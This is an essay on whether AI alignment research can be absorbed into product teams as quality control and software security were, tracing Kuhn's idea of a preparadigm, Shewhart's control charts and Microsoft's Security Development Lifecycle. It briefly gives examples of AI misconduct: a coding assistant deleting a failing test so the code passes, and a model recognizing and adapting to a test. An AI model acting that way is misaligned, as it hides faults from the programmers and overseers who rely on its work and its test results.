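# Codified engineering practice and preparadigmatic alignment research: can AI safety work be absorbed as quality and security were?

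## What is the argument about quality, security and alignment?

Companies that build large AI models employ people to train those models and turn them into products. They also employ people to work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems too capable for people to check directly. For example, if a programmer asks a coding assistant to make a failing test pass, the assistant may delete the test. The program then passes, but the programmer has lost the warning that something is wrong. Alignment researchers look for ways to train and check models that prevent this and still work when the code is too long for anyone to read.

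Each company has to decide where its alignment researchers work. They can form a unit with its own managers and computing power, or they can join the teams that train and ship the models. *The AI Roles Continuum* (2026), a paper on research and engineering jobs in AI, argues for mixing researchers and engineers. It says that siloed teams cannot manage the infrastructure behind the largest models, and that researchers do not simply hand a finished model to engineers. According to the paper, this is why Amazon and Microsoft often place scientists inside product teams, where they get feedback daily. But the argument is about AI research in general, not alignment specifically, and two big companies doing this is only weak evidence that it works.

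People who want product teams to take over alignment work often cite two precedents. Manufacturers handed quality control to production staff, and software companies handed much of security to product teams. Microsoft did this with its Security Development Lifecycle, a set of security steps that it made mandatory for most of its software in 2004. Opponents reply that companies handed over quality and security only once the methods were standard procedure, and that most alignment work is still open-ended research.

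### The terms

Line engineering means the teams that design, build and ship the product. At a carmaker, these teams include the people who design the gearbox and run the assembly line, but not specialists such as lawyers and corrosion researchers.

Absorption is the transfer of a specialist function's work and responsibility to line engineering. An office absorbs typing in a similar way when it closes its typing pool and has managers type their own letters. If the managers type but the pool is still responsible for the spelling, the office has not absorbed typing, because only the work has moved.

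A central team is a specialist unit outside the product teams that sets methods, trains others or reviews their work. In a hospital, for example, infection-control nurses write the hand-washing rules and check that ward staff follow them. A company can likewise absorb most of a function into its product teams and keep a central team for the rest.

The most important term is "codified practice", which means a method written down so that a trained non-specialist can apply it, with a stated test of success and a known error rate. A nurse can run a rapid test for a throat infection without being a microbiologist, because the leaflet explains how to take the swab, a coloured line gives the result, and the manufacturer knows roughly how often the test misses an infection. A checklist is not codified practice in this sense if nobody has counted its failures, even if everyone uses it.

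### Kuhn on fields without a paradigm

Alignment researchers often call their field "preparadigmatic". The idea comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which uses history to explain how sciences develop. Kuhn first used "paradigm" to mean an achievement striking enough to draw researchers away from competing approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. Newton's *Opticks* was one. Before it, no single view of light was generally accepted, and every writer on the subject had to rebuild it from the foundations.

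Electricity is Kuhn's fuller example. In the first half of the eighteenth century there were almost as many views of it as important experimenters. One group took attraction and generation by friction as basic, treated repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound and put off studying conduction. Another held attraction and repulsion to be equally basic. A third thought of electricity as a fluid that runs through conductors, and began from conduction. Each group could explain the effects it started from but struggled with the rest. They all did experiments, and most read each other's work.

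The theory that electricity is a fluid led several of its adherents to try bottling it, which in the 1740s produced the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did more than anything else to win over the other electricians. His theory never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, but to be accepted it only needed to be better than its competitors.

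Before Franklin, researchers studying electricity had no shared exemplars. Kuhn introduced this term in a 1969 postscript for the concrete solved problems from which students learn their field. Every physicist has worked through the inclined plane and the conical pendulum, and approaches new problems by seeing how they resemble these. The early electrical researchers also had no agreed measure of progress. A school can see its own advances, but its rivals dispute the foundations of those advances, so progress in the field as a whole is very hard to judge.

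Researchers in a preparadigmatic field also don't know which facts matter. Kuhn notes that almost none of the early accounts of electricity mention that chaff, once drawn to a rubbed glass rod, bounces off again, because the effect looked mechanical. Anyone writing a standard electrical test in those years would probably have left out repulsion. Opponents of early absorption have this sort of mistake in mind.

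Kuhn also corrects himself in the postscript, which users of the word tend to miss. He came to think that early schools have paradigms too, and that the kind of paradigm changes when a field matures. A mature field's paradigm picks out puzzles, supplies clues to their solution and nearly guarantees that a clever practitioner will succeed. On this later view, one thriving school of alignment research, with its own problems and techniques, would not show that the field had matured.

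A paradigm also differs from a codified practice, and the argument about absorption depends on codified practice. Kuhn held that scientists learn much of what they share by working through examples, as tacit knowledge that rules do not capture, so a mature science may contain a great deal that no manual conveys. Working techniques can also exist before a mature science does. Medicine, calendar making and metallurgy were established crafts early enough to supply the new sciences with facts. So even if alignment is preparadigmatic, it could contain some methods that a trained engineer can apply from instructions, and finding out requires examining the methods one by one.

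### How alignment researchers borrowed the word

Alignment researchers also expressed this idea without using Kuhn's vocabulary. In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of alignment, described its purpose as "deconfusion", meaning getting to the point where one can think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. Its researchers wrote that "we are currently confused about how to precisely name the alignment problem". A field that can't yet state its central problem precisely has no standard puzzles to give newcomers.

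Among alignment researchers, "pre-paradigmatic" now means that the field has no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. *Pre-paradigmatic*, an entry written to explain the research problems of a group named Dovetail, gives this definition and adds that researchers do broadly agree on the cluster of phenomena and problems for which they want a paradigm. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* also introduces the field as pre-paradigmatic.

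Other descriptions of the field fit parts of Kuhn's picture. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey, finds that the research directions share a goal but have no common methodology. Even the goal is not fully settled. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) collects definitions under which a system should follow human values, the goals its designers had in mind, or the norms of the community that uses it, and these can conflict. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes up questions that Nora Ammann has been raising in a series of essays on the philosophy of alignment research, including what counts as evidence and how to measure progress. The paper proposes turning her answers into enforceable rules, such as registering a study's plan in advance. Those rules would codify how research is conducted, but not its techniques.

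However, variety alone does not make a field preparadigmatic. The competing schools Kuhn described disagreed about the foundations of their field, whereas the survey presents its research directions as complementary parts of one effort. Kuhn also set technology and medicine somewhat apart from the natural sciences because they exist to meet an outside need. He wrote that engineers must often take on a problem because it is urgent, whether or not they have the tools to solve it. Much of alignment looks like that kind of problem, and people disagree about whether the field is preparadigmatic.

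### The argument in six steps

The case against moving alignment now runs as follows.

1. Manufacturers and software companies absorbed quality and security only after specialists had codified the methods.
2. Codification is what made the absorption work.
3. Most alignment work is not codified.
4. Absorbing uncodified work freezes methods. Freezing is the persistence of an early method because of the cost of replacing it, although a better one exists or somebody could find it.
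5. Absorption also crowds out exploratory research, meaning work whose useful result, if any, nobody can specify or schedule in advance. It loses people, computing power or attention to work with nearer and more measurable results.
6. So the precedents do not support absorbing alignment now.

The argument concludes only that quality and security give no reason to move alignment, not that alignment belongs in a separate unit. The historical claims and the claim that alignment is immature are enough to establish that conclusion. Freezing and crowding out are additional reasons to expect harm, and someone could reject both and still think the precedents irrelevant.

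Each step of the argument can be tested, but with different kinds of evidence. The claim that codification came before absorption is about the order of events. There would be strong evidence against it if a factory had made its production workers responsible for quality while specialists were still arguing over methods, and quality had then improved. The same would be true if a software company's programmers had worked out the security procedures themselves after taking over the job, because codification would then be a result of absorption.

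Whether codification made the difference is harder to establish. Both successes followed codification, but angry customers or a determined chief executive could have caused them and prompted the manuals too. The argument requires only that codification be necessary for success, so the telling evidence against it would be a company that absorbed an uncodified craft and did well. A company that absorbed fully codified methods and still failed would count little against it.

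The claim that most alignment work is uncodified could be tested by listing the methods and checking, for each one, whether a trained engineer who had no part in inventing it could apply it from written instructions, tell whether it had worked and say how often it fails. If the answer is yes for most methods, the claim is false. But the result depends on how "most" is measured. A company might apply one well-documented procedure to every model it ships while nearly all its alignment researchers study problems for which there is no procedure. Most of its alignment work would then count as codified if measured by use, but not if measured by staff time.

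The fact that a method has lasted doesn't show that it was frozen in place, because good methods last too. The claim about freezing would be refuted if product teams replaced an alignment method with a better one about as fast as a separate research unit does. Some of Kuhn's account also supports the other side. Electricians made faster progress once they had settled on Franklin's imperfect theory, and Kuhn quotes Francis Bacon: "Truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion." Settling early on a flawed method may do less harm than it seems. But Franklin's theory won by persuading other electricians. Kuhn thought that if authority alone decided such contests, particularly authority from outside the profession, the outcome might be a revolution but not a scientific one. A manager who picks the method by reorganizing teams is closer to that case than to Franklin's.

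Budgets and staff lists could test the claim that moving researchers crowds out exploratory work. The claim would fail if exploratory work kept its share of people and computing power as well at companies that moved their researchers as at companies that did not. Kuhn's remarks on insulation suggest why the claim might hold. He thought that scientists shielded from outside demands solve problems quickly partly because they can choose ones they have reason to think they can solve. He was writing about mature sciences, so it is uncertain how much a young field gains from the same protection.

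Quality and security are only two cases. Another could overturn the conclusion if a company absorbed a function as unsettled as alignment and that function flourished. Neither side usually cites such a precedent.

### Three different moves

"Moving alignment into the product teams" can describe three changes, and the argument bears on each of them differently.

A company can transfer a finished technique. For example, researchers could write up a test for deceptive answers, which the training team would run on every new model while the researchers returned to their other problems. This is consistent with the argument if the technique really is codified, because the precedents of quality and security support moving that part of alignment. MIRI uses an example from physics that shows what finishing can involve. Michael Faraday could convey his intuitions about electromagnetism only through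 hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, until James Clerk Maxwell put them into a few lines of mathematics that other people could use without sharing Faraday's intuitions. The danger is in transferring a technique because it runs on a computer when using it still depends on the researchers' intuitions.

A company can also transfer the people who invent techniques, so that they report to a product manager and work to a release date. *The AI Roles Continuum* recommends roughly this for researchers in general. Freezing and crowding out are the most serious worries under this arrangement, but the lack of codification is also an argument for it. If what alignment researchers know is largely tacit, a manual can't teach it to the training team, and the only way to pass it on is to send the researchers. Supporters of absorption can accept that alignment is immature and conclude that its practitioners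 should sit next to the people training the models.

Finally, a company can remove independent review, so that nobody outside the product team has the standing to object to a release. Codifying the work does little to reduce the need for this review. Accounting is thoroughly codified, and companies still do not let the finance department audit itself, because it would have a conflict of interest. A product team reviewing its own release would have the same conflict, even if every alignment method came with a manual and an error rate.

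Reorganizations can make it unclear who holds this reviewing role, and at some companies it was already unclear. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of AI developers and found that none had an established central function coordinating all its risk management. Anthropic scored comparatively well because it had a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving training and deployment decisions. The assessors could not tell, however, whether the officer belonged to the line that makes those decisions or to a second line that advises on and challenges them. Amazon's policy sent reports of a model crossing a danger threshold to the senior vice president in charge of the model's developers, and also to the chief security officer and legal counsel, who are outside that team.

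Where reviewers work doesn't determine whom they answer to. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside assessors work inside AI developers to examine how the developers use their own models. It reports that pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest such review is feasible and valuable, though the pilots were limited in scope and left out some safety-critical uses. An embedded assessor may work beside the engineers without answering to them, while an alignment team in a separate building may report to the executive whose launch it is reviewing.

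## Was quality control codified before production workers took it over?

The dates support the claim that specialists codified quality control before production staff took it over. Engineers at the American telephone company AT&T and its subsidiaries developed the main method in the 1920s, and Japanese production workers took up quality work in large numbers in the 1960s. But those workers did much more than follow instructions, and many American companies had the same instructions but did not use them.

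Quality work in factories began as inspection, with employees checking products they had not made and rejecting the bad ones. Miranti's *From Product Inspection to Statistical Quality Control* traces this practice at the Bell System, AT&T's group of companies, from 1877 to 1929. The group first set up inspection in its plants and divided responsibility for quality among AT&T, its manufacturer Western Electric and the regional telephone companies. From about 1913, regulation and technical limits slowed the group's expansion, so managers looked for lower costs and more reliable equipment. They built a larger organization to coordinate quality work between specialists and the line, and its members began to use probability theory.

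In 1924 Walter Shewhart, a physicist who had taught himself statistics, began interpreting inspection records from Western Electric's Hawthorne works. According to *Introduction Historical Background*, a chapter of a quality control textbook, he saw that the records were of little use for predicting what the factory would make next. He proposed taking samples during production instead, and stopping to adjust the process when a sample looked wrong. The hard part was deciding what counted as wrong, because samples always differ a little.

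### How a control chart works

Shewhart (1931), in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*, compared variation in a factory's output to variation in handwriting. If you try to write a row of identical a's, they still differ, but within a range that makes them recognizably yours. A factory's output also varies within a range, from many small causes that nobody can identify, which Shewhart called chance causes. He called a process "controlled" when past experience lets us predict, at least within limits, how it will vary. He used "assignable" for causes that someone can find and remove, such as a worn drill or a bad batch of metal.

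A control chart is a graph that helps people tell the two apart. Suppose a machine makes parts of which 2% are defective in the long run. Every hour a checker takes 200 parts and counts the defective ones. The average count is four, but luck pushes it up and down. The standard error measures how far luck typically moves the defect rate in a sample, and here it is

√(0.02 × 0.98 / 200) ≈ 0.0099, or about 0.99 percentage points.

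By convention the upper limit is three standard errors above the long-run rate, which gives 2% + 3 × 0.99% ≈ 4.97%. Ten defective parts out of 200 is 5%, which is over the limit. Nine is 4.5%, which is not. (The same sum puts the lower limit below zero, so this chart doesn't have one.)

The operator therefore only has to count the defective parts and call the supervisor if there are ten or more. He or she can do this without knowing the statistics used to set the limit.

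Anyone with the formula can also work out the rule's error rates in advance. If the machine's defect rate is still 2%, about 0.75% of samples will contain ten or more defective parts by chance. If the rate has doubled to 4%, each sample has about a 28% chance of raising the alarm, so the checker will need three or four samples on average to catch the change. The control chart is therefore fully codified practice.

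Shewhart's data show why a calculated limit is better than experienced judgment. One type of telephone apparatus had 15 defective pieces out of 498 in May (3.01%), and another had 3 out of 99 in February (3.03%). The rates are almost equal, but only the first was outside its limits, because chance has a bigger effect on small samples.

He also insisted that only experience, not theory, could justify the limits. In one early trial, his colleagues charted about thirty telephone items that the company made by the million, and removed assignable causes as the charts revealed them. Between 1923–24 and 1926, the average defect rate fell from 1.4% to 0.8%. The trial had no comparison group, so other improvements at the factory may have helped. A smaller trial tested the limits more directly. Engineers took 204 measurements of a cheaper insulating material, and several averages fell outside the limits.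 After they found and removed several causes, every average fell inside. They kept looking for more causes and found none, as the method predicted.

### What moved to the shop floor

Western Electric first published its quality control handbook in 1956. In *Shop Applications*, the part for the factory floor, engineers set the control chart's limits and write the instructions. A checker in the shop takes the samples, counts, plots the points and notifies the supervisor when the chart goes out of control. The handbook says a shop can introduce charts without any special explanation, but it recommends first holding a meeting where an engineer demonstrates the idea with a box of beads.

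A written rule for when a chart should raise an alarm was not always enough, and the company also had to codify the response. The handbook describes an engineer who lost patience with a shop for failing to act on a chart. When someone asked him to list everything that could throw the measurement off, he listed 47 causes. The handbook's remedy is to chart some of those causes earlier in the process, where the shop can practically check them.

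Western Electric also kept its inspectors, who sampled the product to check whether the shop's controls were working. The shop now controlled the process, but it did not make the final decision on whether its output was acceptable.

W. Edwards Deming, a statistician who spent years simplifying Shewhart's ideas for others, argued in *Statistical Control of Quality in Japan* (1969) that the charts also show which level of an organization has to fix a problem. If one sample exceeds the limit, an operator or supervisor can look for a local cause. If every sample stays within the limits but a 2% defect rate is still too high, the operators can't fix this by trying harder, because the fault lies in the process that management gave them. The charts therefore gave a company some basis for deciding which problems to hand to the shop floor.

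### The dates

Inside the Bell System, the gap between codification and absorption was short. Shewhart's ideas circulated in memos, and specialists at Western Electric and Bell Laboratories tested them. The production divisions soon made them part of their regular procedures, apparently before his book came out in 1931, which would put the gap at under seven years.

Other American companies were slow to follow. *Introduction Historical Background* reports that by 1937 only a dozen or so mass-production industries used the methods in normal operation. Most engineers thought their own situation was different, and few statisticians knew the techniques.

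The Second World War changed this. In December 1940, the War Department asked for documents on applying statistics to quality control, according to *75 Years of Quality and Statistics*, a history from the American standards body ASTM. The American Society for Quality Control (ASQC) dates the approval of the first two standards to 27 May 1941. A third followed in 1942. The committee writing them could work quickly partly because it started from an existing ASTM manual. Stanford University gave an intensive course for war industries in 1942, and the War Production Board then set up a national programme whose trainees taught others in their own plants. Foremen attended these courses, but many inspectors and quality specialists did too, so the war did more to spread the methods than to hand them to production workers.

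Japan went further. Deming lectured there on statistical methods in 1950, and Joseph Juran, an American consultant, taught courses on managing quality in 1954. Japanese firms began to write manuals for foremen. *Father of the QC Circle*, a history from the Union of Japanese Scientists and Engineers (JUSE), dates a Mitsubishi Electric manual to February 1954 and a general textbook for foremen to January 1960. In 1961, eight foremen at a round-table discussion asked for a magazine they could use to learn quality control. The first issue appeared in April 1962, and its editor, the engineering professor Kaoru Ishikawa, invited readers to form study groups called quality circles. The first circle registered in May. Ishikawa later described the plan as studying the methods first and then applying them at work. Yoneyama's *Searching for the Origin of "QC Circles"* (2010) likewise finds that companies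 used the magazine as their textbook when starting circles.

The first registered circle came 31 years after Shewhart's book, 12 years after Deming's lectures in Japan, and 8 years after the Mitsubishi manual. Managers and engineers in Japanese line departments were learning the methods before the circles began, so the true gap in Japan is somewhat shorter, but codification still came first.

Armand Feigenbaum, an American quality specialist, argued for spreading the work this widely and called the approach "total quality control". Chan (2014), in *Employee involvement through quality circles*, traces the philosophy of the circles to Feigenbaum's belief that planning for quality succeeds only if everyone from top management to the workers cares about it. Feigenbaum also divided quality work into checking incoming material, designing the process, and controlling and improving it. *Quality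 Management Systems* explains that these tasks need several departments, so senior executives have to coordinate them. Statisticians had already supplied the basic techniques by the time Feigenbaum argued for sharing responsibility more widely.

### Did workers devise the methods themselves?

Quality circles look like a counterexample, because their members solved problems that engineers had not. Juran (1967), in *The QC Circle Phenomenon*, describes three women, aged 18 to 23, who assembled car radios at Matsushita. They sorted the defects by type and found that loose control knobs made up 80% of them and missing mounting brackets another 13%. People disagreed about why the knobs were loose. The women drew a diagram of the possible causes, ran experiments and traced the problem to the way different operators widened a slot with a badly suited screwdriver. They switched to a screwdriver with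 a parallel-sided blade. For the brackets, they had a device built to hold each radio by its brackets, so nobody could forget to fit them. Defects in final assembly fell from 2.2% to 0.6%.

No manual contained those remedies, but the women had a standard way of looking for them. Before a circle chose its first problem, its members took a 10-to-20-hour course on a fixed set of tools, including control charts, histograms, the ranking of defects by frequency and Ishikawa's diagram of causes. Juran credited the circles' success "to an important degree" to this kit. He also thought that circles could become a general way of dealing with cost or safety only after someone developed similar kits for those subjects. This is one consultant's judgment, but it is direct evidence that codification was necessary, which the dates alone can't provide.

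The circles do count against a stricter version of the argument, that line staff can only apply finished solutions. Workers used the kit's codified tools to investigate questions that nobody had answered. But circles kept to problems within their own department, and management gave anything wider to a team that included engineers. The line departments were responsible for achieving quality, though a specialist department usually audited it.

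Toyota is a harder case, because people often credit its line workers with devising methods. When Juran visited its Nagoya plant, each shop department had a bulletin board that typically showed the process flow, the main defects, a diagram of their causes and control charts. So the plant was using the standard tools by the mid-1960s, and the boards are no evidence that Toyota's workers took charge of quality before they had those tools.

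Quality circles may also have started earlier than usually thought. *New Evidence on the Origins of Quality Circles* argues that historians have underestimated the role of Sumitomo Electric, which won the Deming Prize in 1962 with a submission based on its circles. An earlier start would narrow the gap between codification and the circles. But the prize rewarded companies for applying statistics, so Sumitomo's workers probably relied on codified methods.

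### Codified methods that companies did not use

Several accounts hold that American manufacturers dropped statistical quality control after 1945. *Introduction Historical Background* gives two reasons. Many of the women who had worked in inspection and quality departments left, and the veterans who replaced them did not know the methods. Demand also exceeded supply, so companies could sell whatever they made. The University of Saskatchewan's *Development of Quality as a Competitive Advantage* adds that bombing had damaged many rival manufacturing centres abroad. According to Quality Digest, the military and NASA kept using the methods.

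These are short retrospective accounts, and the decline was not universal. Seventeen local quality societies joined in 1946 to form the American Society for Quality Control, which later had more than 43,000 members, and Western Electric was still training its shops in the 1950s. The number of firms that gave up the methods is uncertain. But the slow uptake of the 1930s supports the same conclusion, since companies with access to a tested and published method often didn't adopt it until a customer as powerful as the War Department insisted.

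It happened again in the 1980s, when Japanese competition led American companies to return to statistical methods. Juran reports in *A History of Managing for Quality in the United States* that Eastman Chemical trained 10,000 employees in the methods, but many had no opportunity to use them and forgot much of what they had learned. In his view, many companies had taught solutions before they had identified their problems. The few that did very well had senior managers who took charge of quality personally. Juran also credited Japan's quality revolution to its managers rather than to his and Deming's lectures, since the two had lectured in other countries and none of those had a similar revolution. His view is more believable because it plays down his own role, although he also made his living advising managers.

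None of this refutes the case against absorbing alignment now, because that case requires only that codification be necessary for absorption. But Japan had trained workers, committed managers and an urgent need to sell abroad at the same time, so the dates don't show how much each contributed.

### Why quality control could be codified

Shewhart began with a manufacturer who makes millions of the same thing every year, such as pencils or bars of soap. Repetition makes the limit possible. The 2% in the example comes from a long record of similar parts, which a workshop that built one ship every three years would not have.

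The defects were also measurable. An engineering specification defined them, so two checkers counting the same 200 parts should get about the same number. The limit of ten would be of little use if checkers had to judge whether a part was "elegant".

Feedback was quick too. Western Electric told shops to check as soon as possible after the operation they wanted to control. If a checker finds ten bad parts within the hour, the worn drill that made them is probably still in the machine. If the parts fail years later in customers' homes, someone has to work out which of many past conditions caused the failures.

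Finally, the part does not adapt to the test. Shewhart was willing to bet on the proportion of heads in a hundred coin tosses thirty years ahead, but not on the price of a share. Traders change their behaviour when they learn of a prediction. Bolts, like coins, do not adjust to earlier predictions or measurements.

The people who make and handle the bolt can adapt to inspection, and Western Electric took precautions against this. Checkers were to avoid taking samples at exactly the same time each day, and engineers had to make sure that nobody had sorted out the bad parts before the checker arrived. The handbook also included the rule that "Control charts must never be used to check up on people." With those precautions, a limit based on last year's parts could still work on this year's. A limit is less certain to keep working when the thing being tested can itself respond, as attackers do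 to software defences and as an AI model might if it can recognize a test.

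## Was software security codified before product teams took it over?

Attackers study software defences and look for ways round them, so no fixed set of checks keeps a program secure for good. Microsoft still handed much of its security work to product teams, because it had far too few specialists to do it. But the methods were less fully codified before the handover than they had been in the factories. In February 2002 thousands of Microsoft developers began using security methods that their teachers were still working out, and the company did not have a mandatory process until more than two years later.

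### A few people to review all of Windows

Steve Lipner had worked on computer security for almost thirty years when Microsoft hired him in the late 1990s. He and one other person dealt with vulnerabilities (flaws that let an attacker make a program do something it shouldn't) in products already on sale. Lipner told Stevenson in *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner* that the company also set up the Secure Windows Initiative in early 2000 to rid its products of such flaws. Its two or three members were supposed to review all the code in Windows and report the security bugs for other people to fix. Lipner later called this "a completely naive approach" in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft's Steve Lipner*.

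Close to 9,000 people contributed to Windows, so each reviewer would have had to keep up with about 3,000 of them. The reviewers turned to training instead. Michael Howard's *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (2000, though it also covers events of 2001) describes the "Security Review Days" that he and his colleagues ran. A product team first learned about common flaws from code samples, then looked for similar flaws in its own product, and met the specialists again in the afternoon to go through the results. The specialists trained more than 3,000 people in a year this way and answered over 50 emails a day. They still had to find the more complex bugs themselves, sometimes by studying only ten pages of code at a time.

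In a collection of memories Microsoft published in 2022, Howard recalled that working with teams one by one went well but "simply wasn't scalable". He and a colleague, David LeBlanc, noticed that different teams kept asking the same questions about code, so they put the answers into a book, *Writing Secure Code*, published in December 2001. They wanted the book to cover the basics so they could spend their own time on harder problems.

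### Two months without new features

In 2001 two worms (programs that spread by themselves between computers) hit Microsoft's products and embarrassed the company. That autumn the developers of .NET, a set of components for building and running programs, found some worrying bugs. They stopped all other work until they had fixed enough of the bugs to ship.

The Windows division copied them on a much larger scale. In the last week of January 2002, about four people trained 8,500 in writing secure code by repeatedly filling a 950-seat room. On 1 February everyone stopped ordinary development. For two months they worked out how attackers might attack each part of Windows, read through code, ran attack tests and looked for features they could switch off. A developer had to sign off on every file. The SQL Server, Exchange and Office teams had held their own halts, or "security pushes", by that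 July.

Lipner told Infosecurity Magazine that the specialists were always only one step ahead of the developers, and that their practices for analysing threats were "immature and pretty awful". He also regretted trying to teach everyone penetration testing (attacking a product as an outsider would), because most developers are not good at it.

These memories date from years later, when Lipner had better methods to compare with the old ones. Howard was more positive at the time. He wrote in CODE Magazine's *Threat Modeling* (2002) that threat analysis had become the cornerstone of designing new products at Microsoft, though a method can be central and still be crude. Matt Thomlinson, who was developing security controls for Windows, shared Lipner's low opinion. He told TechSpective's *The Business World Owes a Lot to Microsoft Trustworthy Computing* (2014) that the plan worried him when he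 first saw it because the process was not automated, consistent, repeatable or scalable.

### From the halt to a mandatory process

In late 2002 and early 2003 the specialists added a Final Security Review, an independent check before release, and tried it on Windows Server 2003. According to Network World, Howard said security problems delayed that product by nine months. Microsoft then wrote down what it had learned as the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL).

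Lipner took the proposal to Microsoft's senior leaders in 2004. The chief executive, Steve Ballmer, said the company would do it and would not discuss it any more, and the meeting ended early. The SDL became mandatory on 1 July 2004. It covered software that would handle personal information, connect to a network or run in an organization. Howard estimated that this was about 90% of the company's products in an interview for *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005). Children's games that did none of these things were exempt.

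Lipner (2010) writes in *The Security Development Lifecycle* that the first version was "pretty rough" because his team had developed it quickly from the lessons of the security pushes. The team revised it every six months at first to address new threats and techniques. From October 2007 it made revisions once a year, which left more time to build tools and test changes before requiring them.

### What developers did and what specialists did

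Threat modelling is a structured way of asking how someone might attack a design. A team building an online shop, for example, lists what it has to protect, such as card numbers, and every route by which someone could reach it. For each route, the team estimates how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do, then chooses a countermeasure. Howard often saw teams encrypt the traffic between the customer and the shop when the real danger was that someone would get into the database directly. The team building each component did the modelling, at first with a specialist present. Teams usually identified 20 to 40 threats in a two-hour meeting.

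But the team had no way to tell whether it had missed the forty-first. The instructions also changed as people gained experience. In *Threat Modeling, then and now*, a Microsoft developer admits that when he wrote an earlier article, he had not realized how much a good model depends on a diagram of how data flows through the program. By 2010 Microsoft offered a tool that, in Lipner's words, turned threat modelling from "an expert-led process" into one that any software architect could perform. If that is right, non-specialists became able to use the method some time after Microsoft first required them to use it.

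Static analysis is closer to a factory gauge. A tool examines a program's code without running it normally and flags patterns that often cause trouble, such as buffer overruns. If a program sets aside room for 20 characters and then copies in whatever the user types, a longer entry spills into the neighbouring memory, and an attacker can sometimes craft the spill so that the computer runs it as a command. Microsoft's researchers built two such tools. PREfix needed powerful machines and expert operators, but PREfast was simple enough for developers to run on their own code before adding it to the product.

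The tools were also unreliable. Howard, in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Building More Secure Software*, complained that many miss real vulnerabilities and others produce so many warnings that the real ones are hard to find. When a flaw got through, his team checked whether the tool had missed it, ranked it too low, or flagged it correctly but a person had dismissed the warning. They then adjusted the tools and the training.

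Fuzz testing means feeding a program damaged input to see whether it fails. A tester might open an otherwise valid picture file thousands of times, each time with a different wrong value for the picture's width. Product teams ran these tests, but they had to build or configure a fuzzer for each file type and network protocol. A clean result only means that the fuzzer found no failures in the time it had.

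Specialists kept the Final Security Review for themselves. According to *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005), the central team carried it out two to six months before the software was complete. The product team filled in a questionnaire and sat for an interview. The reviewers then re-examined bugs that the product team had decided were harmless, checked whether the software could withstand attacks recently reported against similar products, and tried to break into major releases. If they found a pattern of flaws, the product team had to fix them and also return to the stage that should have caught them.

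### How much was ready in 2002?

Researchers had studied computer security for decades before the halt. Lipner's conference talk *The Security Development Lifecycle* traces the field from the 1960s, when people broke into systems and patched the holes, through theoretical work in the 1970s to the American government's "Orange Book" criteria for trusted systems in the 1980s. Much of this research tried to prove once and for all that a system was secure. In his 2010 slides, Lipner says that customers didn't want the results and that the projects ended without any real products.

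It also gave ordinary programmers little to work with. Shostack (2022) recalls in *25 Years in Application Security* that hardly any practical advice existed when he published his code review guidelines in 1996. Even in 2005, Lipner and Howard found that graduates who had taken security courses were more likely to have studied encryption than buffer overruns. So security had a mature body of theory, but it addressed different problems from the ones the worms exploited.

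The specialists at Microsoft had already started work on those problems. They first wrote down a threat modelling method in a 1999 internal document (Shostack, 2008, *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*). Developers had used PREfix on Windows 2000, and *Writing Secure Code* came out just before the halt. The 8,500 people therefore had a book, some tools and a written method, but nobody had tried all of these together on anything as large as Windows.

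Product teams then helped to improve the codified practice. *Inside the Windows security push* (Howard and Lipner, 2003) lists a new process among the results of the halt. The second edition of *Writing Secure Code*, published in December 2002, included the lessons of a year of pushes, according to eWeek. Some features of the SDL began as accidents. Microsoft held the 2002 push late in development only because Windows happened to be at that stage. It later concluded that the timing was good, since developers could also review old code they had not changed.

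Whether codification came first therefore depends on when Microsoft's product teams took over security. The better date is July 2004, when security became their permanent duty. By then Microsoft had a written process, though still a rough one, based on lessons from the security pushes. A February 2002 date would mean the teams took over before the methods were ready, but that month's halt was a temporary campaign that specialists organized, so responsibility had not yet moved to the product teams.

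That order of events fits the argument against moving alignment work into product teams, but it contradicts the usual account, in which specialists finish a method before handing it over. Here, the specialists developed the method by watching thousands of developers use a poor version of it. The Bell System's engineers had also tested control charts in working factories, but on a few products at a time.

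### Did security improve?

Microsoft publishes a security bulletin when it fixes a flaw in a released product. In 2004 a Microsoft security engineer passed on these bulletin counts from Bill Gates, the company's chairman. The Windows row includes only bulletins the company rated critical or important.

| Product | Periods compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Server | First 320 days of Windows 2000 and of Windows Server 2003 | 40 | 9 |
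| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000 | 21 months before and after Service Pack 3 | 7 | 1 |

The size of the improvement in Windows depends on which count is used. Naraine's 2005 report on the SDL paper gave 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Windows Server 2003, a fall of 61%. The earlier figures show a fall of 78%. In an interview for Microsoft, Howard claimed a 63% reduction in critical and important vulnerabilities over the first year.

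Luck is an unlikely explanation even for the smallest numbers. If each of the eight Exchange bulletins had been equally likely to fall before or after the service pack, one or none would have fallen after it only 9 times in 256, or about 3.5% of the time. (Flaws don't arrive as independently as coin tosses, because a researcher who finds one often finds several more nearby, so the true figure is probably higher.)

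A bigger problem is the lack of a comparison group, so nobody knows how many bulletins the same products would have needed without the pushes. Outside researchers may have lost interest in SQL Server, or already found its easiest flaws. Microsoft also did the counting. Its *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) explains that Windows 2000 came out before the company had its current four-level severity scale, so staff rated the old bulletins retroactively. Bulletins also leave out some flaws. An analyst quoted in Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003) distrusted them because Microsoft sometimes fixed flaws in service packs without announcing it.

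Lipner and Howard called the results encouraging but warned that it was premature to claim conclusively that the SDL had improved security. They noted that the samples were small and the periods short.

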